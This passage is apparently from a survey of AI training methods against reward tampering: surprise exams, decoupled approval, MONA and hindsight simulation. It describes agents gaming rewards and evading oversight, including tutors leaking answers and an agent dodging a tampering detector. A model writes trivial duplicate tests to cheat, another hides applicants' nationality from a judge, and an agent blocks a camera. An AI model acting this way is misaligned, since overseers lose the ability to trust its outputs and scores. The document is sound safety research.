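Examining the listener after every conversation would be tedious, so in *Humans as a truth channel* Armstrong suggests a surprise exam after about one conversation in a thousand. If ε is the probability of an exam, the explainer's expected reward is ε times the listener's chance of passing, and the same conversation maximises this for any ε above zero. As with Christiano's random scoring, the explainer must be unable to tell which conversations count. Models that can detect when they are being tested might not meet this condition.

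### Understanding or a compressed answer table

Commenters doubted that a large set of questions would be enough. One asked why an explainer would teach anything when it could compress all the answers into a table for the listener to memorise. Armstrong replied that the table would have to run on a human mind, and that understanding helps people run things like that.

A commenter on another copy of the post suggested how the trick might work. The explainer gets the listener to memorise a string of information as a "memory palace", an imagined building with an object in each place. The translator then turns a technical question into something like "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". The listener answers correctly without having learned anything about the subject.

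Armstrong conceded that this could work if people did better with a memory palace than with understanding. But he called it brittle, because both AIs need to know the exact sequence of objects. He suggested breaking it by making the AIs less certain about each other. They could still develop a shared code without exchanging messages, because they start from the same beliefs and training rewards them together. A translator that had not trained with the explainer would be a stronger safeguard because it would not know the code. A buyer who understood her penalty could still answer questions about the penalty, no matter who worded them.

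Memorising and understanding are not always clearly distinct. A buyer who remembers her two monthly payments, the date the payment changes and the penalty has memorised a small table, but she can use it to answer thousands of questions about her loan. It can also help her decide whether to sign, which a list of imagined objects could not.

### Who picks the questions, and whether they matter

In the comments on *Humans as a truth channel*, someone objected that an untrustworthy AI could explain something easy and unrelated to reality, and its listener would still pass. Armstrong answered that neither AI chooses the questions. But he also said that the explainer's own estimate might serve as the answer key, which would be necessary for forecasts whose outcome nobody knows yet. In that case the exam shows only that the listener shares the explainer's beliefs, so a listener could score well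 by learning a false belief that is easy to teach.

Another commenter objected that if the questions sample the AI's beliefs evenly, most of the changes between P and P′ may be trivial to humans, and a listener could pass while missing the one that matters. Armstrong agreed and tentatively suggested having a third, adversarial AI write the questions. It would earn reward when the translator put the odds near 50-50, the explainer could find the answer and the listener got it wrong. He immediately doubted the last condition, because the questions should be hard but not impossible.

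The same commenter thought it might be difficult to give both AIs identical starting beliefs. An older copy of the explainer could serve as the translator, but that fails if the explainer learned the new evidence before other things that the translator needs to know. Armstrong considered this problem less serious. Another commenter could not think of any large, automatically generated set of questions that people can understand only after someone rewords them. Many technical questions, such as the value of one parameter in a huge simulated system, have no plain version.

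Four months later, Armstrong (2017), in *Understanding the important facts*, admitted that the exam rewards understanding of many variables that are mostly pointless, such as the air pressure in Antarctica. He proposed another test, in which a person understands the important facts about a situation if no short statement that improves her understanding would radically change her opinion of it. The buyer who heard the confident explanation fails this test because one sentence about the penalty would change her mind. True facts can also alarm people needlessly, so Armstrong allowed for further statements that would reverse the change. Turning the test into a reward would require a search for all of these statements, and he did not say how to do it.

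### An exam used to train AI tutors

Recent work on AI tutors shows that the design of the exam matters a lot. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained a tutor by rewarding it when a simulated student could solve the problem they had just discussed. The student could still see what the tutor had said, so without a penalty for giving away solutions, the tutor maximised the student's success by leaking the answers.

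Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, set a stricter exam. The student, a language model, had to solve an unseen variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. It could reread its own earlier writing but not the tutor's. The reward was the student's improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so a rise from 40 to 70 per cent correct counted as 0.5.

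Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but a tutor trained on this exam alone still did so in 61 per cent of conversations, and its students improved just as much. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward. They added a judge model that withheld the reward if the tutor gave away the solution or said anything false. An exam like Armstrong's might likewise remove the incentive to give answers away, yet the AI might still do so often.

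The full method encouraged some good teaching that the reward didn't explicitly include. The largest tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning. But training also removed the habit of gradually withdrawing help and assigning independent work, because their benefits come after the single problem the exam is based on.

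## Decoupled approval: scoring an action other than the one carried out

Decoupled approval is a training method based on separation by occasion. Unlike Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, it lets people hear every explanation the system delivers, because the score is for a separately drawn draft.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as a way to remove the reward for tampering, which means corrupting the score instead of earning it. Its main example is a personal assistant that earns reward when its user is satisfied. A companion paper, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), describes how such an assistant could get its user addicted to games. Her preferences would become easier to predict and satisfy, and her ratings would rise, although she might never have agreed to this beforehand.

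### Approval and decoupled feedback

The method joins two older ideas. Paul Christiano proposed the first, approval-directed agents, in 2014. An agent is an AI system that takes actions. Most designs give it a goal and leave it to work out which actions achieve that goal. Christiano's agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It relies on the overseer to foresee the consequences of an action, so its choices are limited by his judgment. At chess, it makes the moves he considers good, even if better ones exist. But the agent also gains nothing by acting now to raise its later ratings, because each choice depends only on the rating of that one action.

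A single action can still corrupt its own rating if the overseer gives the rating after the action is taken. Christiano's scheme allowed a solution because the overseer could also rate actions the agent had not taken.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) developed the second idea, decoupled feedback. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. An ordinary learning agent finds out how good a situation is only by being in it, so nothing contradicts the reading in the shower. With decoupled feedback, the robot can learn about one situation while in another. In the kitchen, for example, it can ask someone how useful it is for a robot to stand in the shower.

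Everitt and colleagues proved when this is enough. If at most *q* places give corrupt reports and the robot can collect reports about the shower from more than 2*q* places, the majority must be right. With one corrupt place, three reports are enough, because the two accurate ones agree. A single report from a place the designers have secured, such as their laboratory, is also enough.

Some limit on corruption is necessary. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption differs so that the readings are the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same way in both, so whatever earns it a high true reward in one earns it a low true reward in the other.

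The majority vote works for faults that depend on where the robot is. A broken sensor in the shower distorts every report the robot receives there, whatever the report is about, but doesn't affect reports received in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues expected other errors, such as a supervisor's misjudgements, to need different assumptions.

### The algorithm

Uesato and colleagues combine the two ideas in a setting they call a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, which includes the people in it and whatever device records the scores. The agent carries out an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. The agent also submits a query *k*, which is an action for the judge to score. The judge's true score for that action is δ(*s*, *k*). The system records this score after action *a* has changed the world, so the recorded score may differ from the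 true one.

The method's guarantee depends on one assumption about that difference:

recorded score = δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s′*).

The added amount, *c*(*s′*), can depend on what the agent has just done, but it must be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Pressing a button that adds ten points to the next score would be an example.

The simpler of their two algorithms is a policy gradient. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the adjustable numbers θ determine those probabilities. The algorithm runs as follows:

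1. Set the starting values of θ.
2. Observe the current state *s*.
3. Draw an action *a* from the policy. Separately, draw a query *k* from the same policy.
4. Carry out *a*. The world moves to *s′*.
5. Receive the recorded score for *k*, corruption included.
6. Change θ by α × (recorded score) × ∇log π(*k* | *s*), then return to step 2.

The term ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction to change θ to make *k* more likely, and α sets the step size. A high score makes the queried action more likely in future. The algorithm maximises only the next score, because approval already accounts for an action's later effects. If the action queried in step 3 is the one carried out, the result is ordinary training on approval, called *coupled approval*.

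Uesato and colleagues compare their method to one in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The action can't corrupt a score that already exists, but this approach is impractical because the person would have to keep pace with the agent, whereas decoupling lets the judge answer later.

### Why the added amount cancels out

The proof concerns the average change to θ in a given state. Leaving out α, this is the average of

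[δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s′*)] × ∇log π(*k* | *s*).

Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms. The first, the average of δ(*s*, *k*) × ∇log π(*k* | *s*), is what training would produce without corruption. We still have to show that the second, the average of *c*(*s′*) × ∇log π(*k* | *s*), is zero.

The new state *s′* depends on the action *a*, and the algorithm drew *a* and *k* independently. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the second term equals

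(average of *c*(*s′*)) × (average of ∇log π(*k* | *s*)).

To find the second average, weight each possible query by its probability and add up:

Σ π(*k* | *s*) × ∇log π(*k* | *s*) = Σ ∇π(*k* | *s*) = ∇ Σ π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. The second term is therefore zero for any size of corruption. Adding the same amount to every score pushes every action up equally, but the probabilities must still sum to 1, so on average none of them moves.

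Suppose a mortgage assistant can give a buyer either a plain or a flattering explanation of an offer, and an adviser judges the explanation. The plain one merits a score of 2 and the flattering one merits 1. A buyer who hears the flattering explanation praises the assistant to the adviser, which puts the adviser in a good mood and adds 5 to the next score he gives. Under coupled approval, the adviser always scores the explanation the buyer has just heard. The plain one gets 2 and the flattering one gets 6, so training favours flattery.

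With decoupling and even odds, there are four equally likely cases. The last column shows the change to θ, assuming θ is a single number and increasing it makes the flattering explanation more likely. At even odds, this change is plus half the recorded score if the adviser scored the flattering explanation and minus half if he scored the plain one.

| Buyer hears | Adviser scores | Recorded score | Push towards flattery |
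|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 2 | −1 |
| Flattering | Plain | 7 | −3.5 |
| Plain | Flattering | 1 | +0.5 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 6 | +3 |

The plain explanation now averages 4.5 and the flattering one 3.5. Both have gained 2.5 points, so the true difference of one point is unchanged. The average push is −0.25, away from flattery. Coupled approval produces only the first and last rows, and its average push is +1, toward flattery.

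The cancellation holds only on average. The last row still pushes the assistant strongly towards flattery, and it takes many scores for the rows to balance out. If the adviser's mood added 50 points instead of 5, the average would stay the same, but the individual pushes would be much larger and training would be noisier.

### A version in which the amount did not cancel

Uesato and colleagues' second algorithm uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They tried a simple form of it on a problem with two actions. The good action deserved a score of 1, while the bad one deserved 0 but added 10 to the next score. Although the algorithm sampled the action to carry out and the action to be scored separately, its estimate for the bad action was almost always higher.

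The two draws were independent at any moment but correlated over the course of training. While the bad action had the higher estimate, the agent often carried it out and often asked about it, so most updates to the bad action's estimate came when scores were inflated. Whenever the good action's estimate was higher, the agent mostly stopped corrupting the scores. The good action's estimate was then updated with ordinary scores, dropped sharply and fell below the bad action's again.

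The remedy is to divide the size of each update by the probability of the query, so that rare queries count for more. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates approaches the true difference in approval. Even when the added amount is the same for every query, a developer who simply drew two explanations and scored one of them could still reward tampering, depending on how the training algorithm used the scores.

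### The REALab experiment

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent can tamper with its own scores. The system stores each score as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

The agent's task was to collect apples. Small apples, worth 1 point each, were in a large room. A large apple, worth 10 points, was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Picking up the large apple ended the episode (one attempt at the task), so the best plan was to collect the small apples first.

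The judge was a neural network taken from another agent, which had learned the task with secure rewards that no block could alter. The network predicted the total future reward for any action. The approval score was its prediction for the queried action minus its average prediction for all available actions. These scores did nothing to discourage tampering.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and true scores ever differed by more than 10. The return is the total true reward in an episode.

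| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with standard training went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agent with decoupled approval disturbed the blocks no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from touching them. The 6 per cent that remained with decoupled approval therefore looks accidental.

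Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Coupled approval reduced tampering from 78 to 18 per cent, because an agent that maximises only its next score has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. It gathered apples until its path brought it close to a block, then picked the block up. Decoupling removed the remaining incentive. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to show a difference between the two methods, since repeated runs of one method could differ by almost a point. The drop in tampering from 18 to 6 per cent is more reliable, because rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs of the approval methods, although each method had only two runs. With Q-learning, the tampering rate was 26 per cent for coupled approval, 19 per cent for decoupled approval without the correction and 12 per cent with it.

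Decoupling adds more when the task often brings the agent near something it can tamper with. Kumar and colleagues note that tampering is easier to avoid when the task involves inanimate objects than when the agent has to talk to its supervisor. If an explainer's listener is also its judge, every sentence can influence the score, so approval without decoupling would probably achieve less than it did in the apple task.

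The tampering detector was a second neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It reduced the reward in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode when that probability passed one half. It caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent with standard training. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

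Williams and Carroll found the same weakness in their judge model, which let through the chatbot that talked users out of booking. If a filter catches known tricks, the model is still rewarded for finding new ones. Decoupled approval doesn't need anyone to recognise the trick. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, makes this point in the Alignment Newsletter with the example of an assistant that could rewrite the file containing its user's ratings. When the assistant asks about this action, the user only has to see that rewriting a file doesn't help her, not that it would also corrupt the ratings.

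The two approaches can also work together, with decoupling removing the reward for tampering and a detector adding a penalty. When Uesato and colleagues added the detector to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6 to 2 per cent.

### When the judge has to read what is being scored

In REALab, asking about an action is harmless because a question about throwing a block doesn't move the block. But a judge has to read an explanation to score it, so the explanation can still influence the judge.

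Suppose the adviser no longer hears from the buyer, but the flattering explanation is written so well that he overrates it by 5 points whenever he reads it. He then scores it 1 + 5 = 6, whichever explanation the buyer heard, and scores the plain one 2. These are the same scores that made coupled approval favour flattery, so decoupling makes no difference. At even odds, the average push towards flattery is again +1.

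The proof fails at the step that separated the two averages, which required the added amount to depend only on the action carried out. Here the amount depends on the query *k*, so it is no longer independent of ∇log π(*k* | *s*), and their product doesn't average to zero. Collecting the score before delivering the explanation would not help either, because the adviser would still have to read the draft.

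Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it can raise the recorded score specifically for queries about itself. They say such actions violate their assumption, which they consider too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions. The mortgage example shows when this suspicion is reasonable.

Suppose the adviser would not fall for the flattering draft on its own, but a buyer who has heard it tells him how pleased she is that refinancing is free. He believes her and adds 5 points to the next draft if it makes the same promise. He adds these points only if the assistant has delivered the flattering explanation, which it does with probability *p*, so the flattering draft scores 1 + 5*p* on average and the plain one scores 2. The plain draft does better as long as *p* is below 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the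 scores are 1.5 and 2, and training makes flattery rarer still. At 50 per cent, they are 3.5 and 2, and training makes flattery more common. So in this case decoupling protects an assistant that rarely flatters to begin with.

A draft that fools the adviser directly has no such threshold. It gets 6 against 2 even if the assistant writes it once in a thousand times, because it gets the boost whenever he reads it. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote wouldn't help either, because it relies on most reports coming from places without corruption, and a misleading text misleads its readers wherever they are. More judges would help only if the text failed to persuade most of them.

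Decoupling can still be worthwhile for explanations, because the two kinds of influence can occur together. Suppose the flattering draft fools the adviser into scoring it *b* points too high, and the buyer's praise adds 5 points to his next score, as in the first example. Under coupled approval, the flattering explanation gets 6 + *b* against the other's 2 and wins even if *b* is zero. Under decoupled approval, the 5 points cancel out, and it wins only if *b* is greater than 1, the true difference in merit. An adviser who opens the contract and checks the promise may well be fooled by less than that.

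REALab did not test any of this. According to Kumar and colleagues, the blocks let an agent shift its scores or change the current one, but did not let it permanently raise the score for one particular action. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges who read persuasive text.

### Tampering with the judge or exploiting his mistakes

Some researchers would not count fooling the judge with a draft as tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve that term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude gaming, in which the agent exploits flaws in that process without altering it. Williams and Carroll called their chatbot's behaviour "feedback gaming" because tampering suggested a deeper and more lasting change in the user, though they note that the mathematics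 could fit either term.

If the adviser misjudges one draft and is otherwise unchanged, his true score δ is wrong. The draft then breaks a different assumption of the method, that the judge's approval is accurate. If the draft leaves him believing that refinancing is always free, "tampering" is a better description. The guarantee needs both assumptions, so it fails in either case.

The formal setting also assumes that the judge's information is correct. Kumar and colleagues point out that a supervisor with inaccurate news sources may approve of things he would otherwise reject, whereas his bank balance doesn't depend on what he believes. A judge of explanations is especially vulnerable to this, because the text in front of him may be his main source of facts about the subject.

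### Predicting effects that never happened

Judging is difficult even when nobody misleads the judge. Under decoupled approval, the adviser often scores a draft that the buyer never heard, so he has to imagine her response, whereas under coupled approval he can watch what happens after she hears the explanation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling may make approval harder to give. Their simulated judge did not face this difficulty because it had already learned the long-term value of every action from true rewards. A developer who had such a judge for mortgage explanations would already have solved much of the problem.

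One suggestion in the paper is to let the AI system help its judge assess the options. For explanations, that would give the explainer a second text to influence the judge with. A separately trained assistant would be safer for the same reason that a separately trained translator was safer in Armstrong's exam.

Human scores also take a lot of time to collect. The agents in REALab trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the amount of feedback needed may fall substantially. But decoupling is unlikely to reduce it, since averaging out the noise from corrupted scores takes extra data.

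The method also does nothing to prevent the first act of tampering. REALab resets the blocks after every episode, as Shah notes, while in many real cases the damage would be permanent. An agent that tampers by chance gets no encouragement to do it again, which is enough if each act does only a little harm but doesn't help if a single act rewrites the reward program. Persuasion probably falls somewhere in between. An adviser who has come to believe that refinancing is free may be corrected by a colleague, or may misjudge drafts for months.

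A habit may also persist after its reward is removed, as it did in the AI tutors that kept giving away solutions. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a model might also learn to tamper in situations that never came up in training.

### Later work

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applies similar thinking to language models. It warns that language is a convincing medium for manipulating human judgement, and suggests that someone other than the person interacting with a system could evaluate its behaviour. This separates the roles by person, which also leaves the judge route open.

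*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupling as a particularly pure version of process-based feedback, which scores individual actions or steps, whereas outcome-based feedback scores the final result. Decoupling is purer because it prevents the score from depending directly on outcomes. An assistant that receives scores for its individual actions may still change its user's preferences, but the change doesn't affect the scores of the actions that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce them. The paper also explains that tampering is hard to catch from its results because innocuous decisions can add up to a large effect, and it is unclear how to measure whether a system has changed its users' preferences.

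A more recent method, *MONA* (2025), cites decoupled approval and likewise combines one-step training with a judge who looks further ahead.

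## MONA: a judge who predicts effects and never sees them

Under decoupled approval, the judge often has to estimate the effects of an explanation that the listener never heard. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a later method from Google DeepMind, the judge always has to estimate effects without seeing them. He scores each step as soon as the AI system takes it, based on how useful he expects it to be, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. Sebastian Farquhar and his colleagues, who describe the method in *MONA*, want to prevent harmful plans even when nobody can recognise them as harmful. They had in mind agents that act over many steps, but an explainer often takes only one, which limits how much the method can help the listener.

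### One-step and multi-step reward hacking

The DeepMind researchers divide reward hacking into two kinds. In one-step reward hacking, a single undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot pleases a user by agreeing with his false belief. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. For example, an agent might block a sensor and then do what the sensor would have caught.

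Suppose the mortgage assistant first draws up a checklist of what the buyer should know. It then writes an explanation, which the adviser marks against the checklist. A thorough checklist includes the refinancing penalty, while a narrow one covers only the first monthly payment. Here are some invented scores:

| Checklist | Score for the checklist | Score for the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
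| Thorough | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Narrow | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total score, so it favours the narrow checklist. MONA rewards the choice of checklist only by that checklist's own score, so it favours the thorough one, which scores 7 to the narrow one's 5. This works even if the adviser doesn't recognise the scheme, as long as he finds the narrow checklist slightly worse.

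### The objective and what it removes

Let R be the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + the expected value of [γR(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ²R(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA maximises

R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + A(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where A is the approval, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both objectives can produce an agent that plans ahead. With the first, training finds whatever early steps lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why they work. With the second, the foresight comes from the judge, so training reinforces a plan only as far as he expects it to succeed.

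An agent has a *control incentive* over anything that its action can affect and that in turn affects the reward it maximises. Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that an ordinary agent has control incentives over the current and all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a causal diagram. For the ordinary agent, a path runs from the action through each later situation to a reward it maximises. The MONA agent doesn't maximise later rewards, so there is no such path.

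The MONA paper acknowledges that the agent still "has incentives to manipulate the source of non-myopic approval", for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. For an explainer with a separate judge, MONA therefore closes the listener and relay routes but leaves the judge route open.

The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The first step of a hack may look good for some other reason, and the agent can then learn it by accident and exploit it later. An agent may also have picked up goals of its own that lead it to plan ahead in ways training never rewarded.

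MONA can also reduce performance. If the approval equals what an expert would achieve by taking over after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because the expert's choice is always among its options. But it will tend to miss good moves whose value the judge can't see. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An explainer could likewise miss a good analogy because the adviser didn't see its value.

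### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the two tasks that used language models, both agents received the same step-by-step scores and differed only in whether later rewards also reinforced earlier steps.

In the programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short problem, each pairing an input with its expected output. A judge model scored the tests for validity and correctness but wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

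After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests not used in training. It had also tried cheating, but training didn't reinforce it.

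A judge that checked only correctness would have no reason to score thorough tests above easy ones. Filan (2025) raised this problem in an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers. Lindner thinks the judge model also had a slight bias towards thorough tests, although nobody had asked for it, and he says the team never tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers the bias realistic, since a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd. The result therefore depends on the judge scoring the honest first step at least slightly higher. If the judge scored both options equally, the outcome would depend on how the agent tended to behave before training.

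In the loan task, the agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, but they built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A judge model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

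The ordinary agent exceeded that limit and almost never received the penalty, because its summaries conveyed the nationality in a way the judge model didn't recognise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected its reward.

The penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on covertly. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

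The last task used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box in the hole earned a point, but the designers wanted the agent to push in only one, and the camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both by first blocking the camera with one of them. MONA's approval was based on how well an agent with the intended behaviour was calculated to do from each position. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the DeepMind team's published data to confirm the contrast between the ordinary agent and MONA. The ordinary agent, a small neural network, ended up hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent hacked in 0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

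MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that had hacked every time when training began. Adding random errors to the approval made one-step agents less reliable at the task. Letting them plan a few steps ahead restored performance without hacking, but the hacking returned when they planned further ahead.

### What happened when outcomes reached the score

The researchers used the loan task to test whether a simulated outcome is a safe aid for the judge. It may seem safe, since the agent in training doesn't control what happens in the simulation. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, instead of having a judge model assess it. The frozen model accepted or rejected the loan, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time.

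The hacking returned, and the agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, though that model had never seen the nationality and nobody had trained it to look for clues. Changing the nationality in an application again changed the decision. One-step training had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but the agent could still learn how a fixed reader reacts, because those reactions determined the outcome on which it was scored.

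If the frozen model were a simulated home buyer, this would be the relay route. The buyer would read the explanation, the adviser would score what she did next, and the assistant would learn to draw reactions from her that score well.

Under ordinary training, the agent had found a similar trick by itself. Early on, its summaries also influenced a frozen model, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agent found a version that worked better with its own trained second step and worse with the frozen model.

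The researchers list six ways of producing the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The judge predicts how he would finish the task himself, and approves an action if it would help him.
2. The judge predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The judge relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The judge finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
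5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the judge scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the final reward determines the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The main language-model experiments used the second design, and the frozen model shows the danger of the fourth. The third can fail less obviously, because traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the judge why. The judge would then approve the hack based on an accurate forecast.

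A judge's own imagination can have the same effect. Filan discusses Richard Ngo's objection, in which a judge reads the first paragraph of a book that an AI is writing. The judge imagines that the book will sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. Filan concludes that the danger arises when a judge foresees the good result but not how it would come about, and so rewards the plan. A judge who doesn't foresee the result gives no credit for it, and one who understands how it would come about rejects the plan. Lindner agrees that this problem would defeat the method, but expects it to be uncommon when a person does the predicting. However, an adviser might easily make this mistake if he correctly predicts that a buyer will go home happy but overlooks the false promise that will make her happy.

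### Why a persuasive explanation is a one-step hack

A persuasive explanation can earn its reward in one step. If the assistant falsely writes that a clause permits free refinancing and the adviser believes it, the assistant gets a high score at once, so cutting the link to later rewards changes nothing. For this reason, the researchers class sycophancy as one-step reward hacking and state that MONA can't solve it. Lindner calls the usual training on human ratings "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimises one response at a time. A developer who has an adviser score single explanations before any buyer reads them does much the same.

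MONA helps more when an explainer deals with the same people repeatedly. An assistant could use its first conversation to convince the adviser that refinancing is usually free, so that he approves later explanations that rely on this. Training on the whole series of scores would reinforce that first conversation for its later benefits. MONA would reinforce it only for its immediate reward, which might still be high if the adviser believes the claim straight away.

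Predicting effects is difficult, so the researchers suggest, among other aids, letting the agent argue for its action before the judge scores it. They warn that this "can make single-step reward hacking more likely". An explainer's judge runs a similar risk even without this aid, because the explanation he scores is itself an attempt to convince someone.

The researchers still consider it progress to replace multi-step hacks with one-step hacks. A single step gives an agent fewer ways to deceive the judge, less time to reach situations he doesn't understand, and less room to do damage. In the programming task, for example, agents sometimes used the one-step hack of writing code that only listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long code limited this.

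Persuasion rarely has such a convenient symptom. The researchers advise developers to choose the largest step the judge can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps make some falsehoods easier to spot, but an adviser who scored a mortgage explanation one sentence at a time could approve every sentence without noticing that none mentioned the penalty.

In the comments on the team's post about *MONA*, one reader worried that an agent using a computer would learn to impress its judges instead of doing anything useful. Rohin Shah, one of the developers, replied that an occasional mistaken approval need not matter. If the judge approves a click on the wrong link, he can approve going back at the next step. Shah would also let the judge see the immediate result of each action, which slightly relaxes the ban on showing the judge outcomes. A mortgage assistant may have no chance to correct a mistake, because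 the buyer may already have signed.

Another participant proposed that AI debaters argue over each step in front of a human rater, who would mark down any step he couldn't follow, even a correct one. That rule would suit explanations because it rewards clarity as well as the right conclusion. However, the debaters' arguments would add more persuasive text that could mislead the rater.

### The opposite advice: judge after the outcome

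Under MONA, the AI can still raise a predicted score by making the judge too optimistic. To address this weakness, Liang and colleagues recommend Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows the judge an outcome before he gives any feedback.

Nobody wants to make thousands of people buy the wrong television for the sake of training data, so the outcome comes from a simulation:

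1. An AI adviser talks to a simulated customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts events, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution.
4. With this knowledge, the customer compares the service in two conversations and chooses the better one.
5. Training makes the adviser more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

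The adviser's words can still influence what the customer decides. But the world model doesn't take the conversation into account, so Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate one gives the adviser no incentive to distort its predictions.

They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, simulated the customer and served as the world model. The table shows results for shopping with one of the smaller models they trained as advisers. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. True utility, described earlier, is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase.

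| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, the adviser's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training with immediate feedback went on, customers became happier but their purchases got worse. With hindsight feedback, their purchases improved, and the small world model did nearly as well as the large one despite its poorer predictions. Hindsight training also led to better purchases and fewer regrets in the experiment with 200 people. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's in 95 per cent of cases.

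The judge has to see far enough ahead for hindsight to help. Suppose he sees *N* steps after the conversation, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a single step can vary by at most *d*. Ignoring everything after those *N* steps can then distort the comparison between two advisers by no more than

γᴺ⁺¹ × *d* / (1 − γ).

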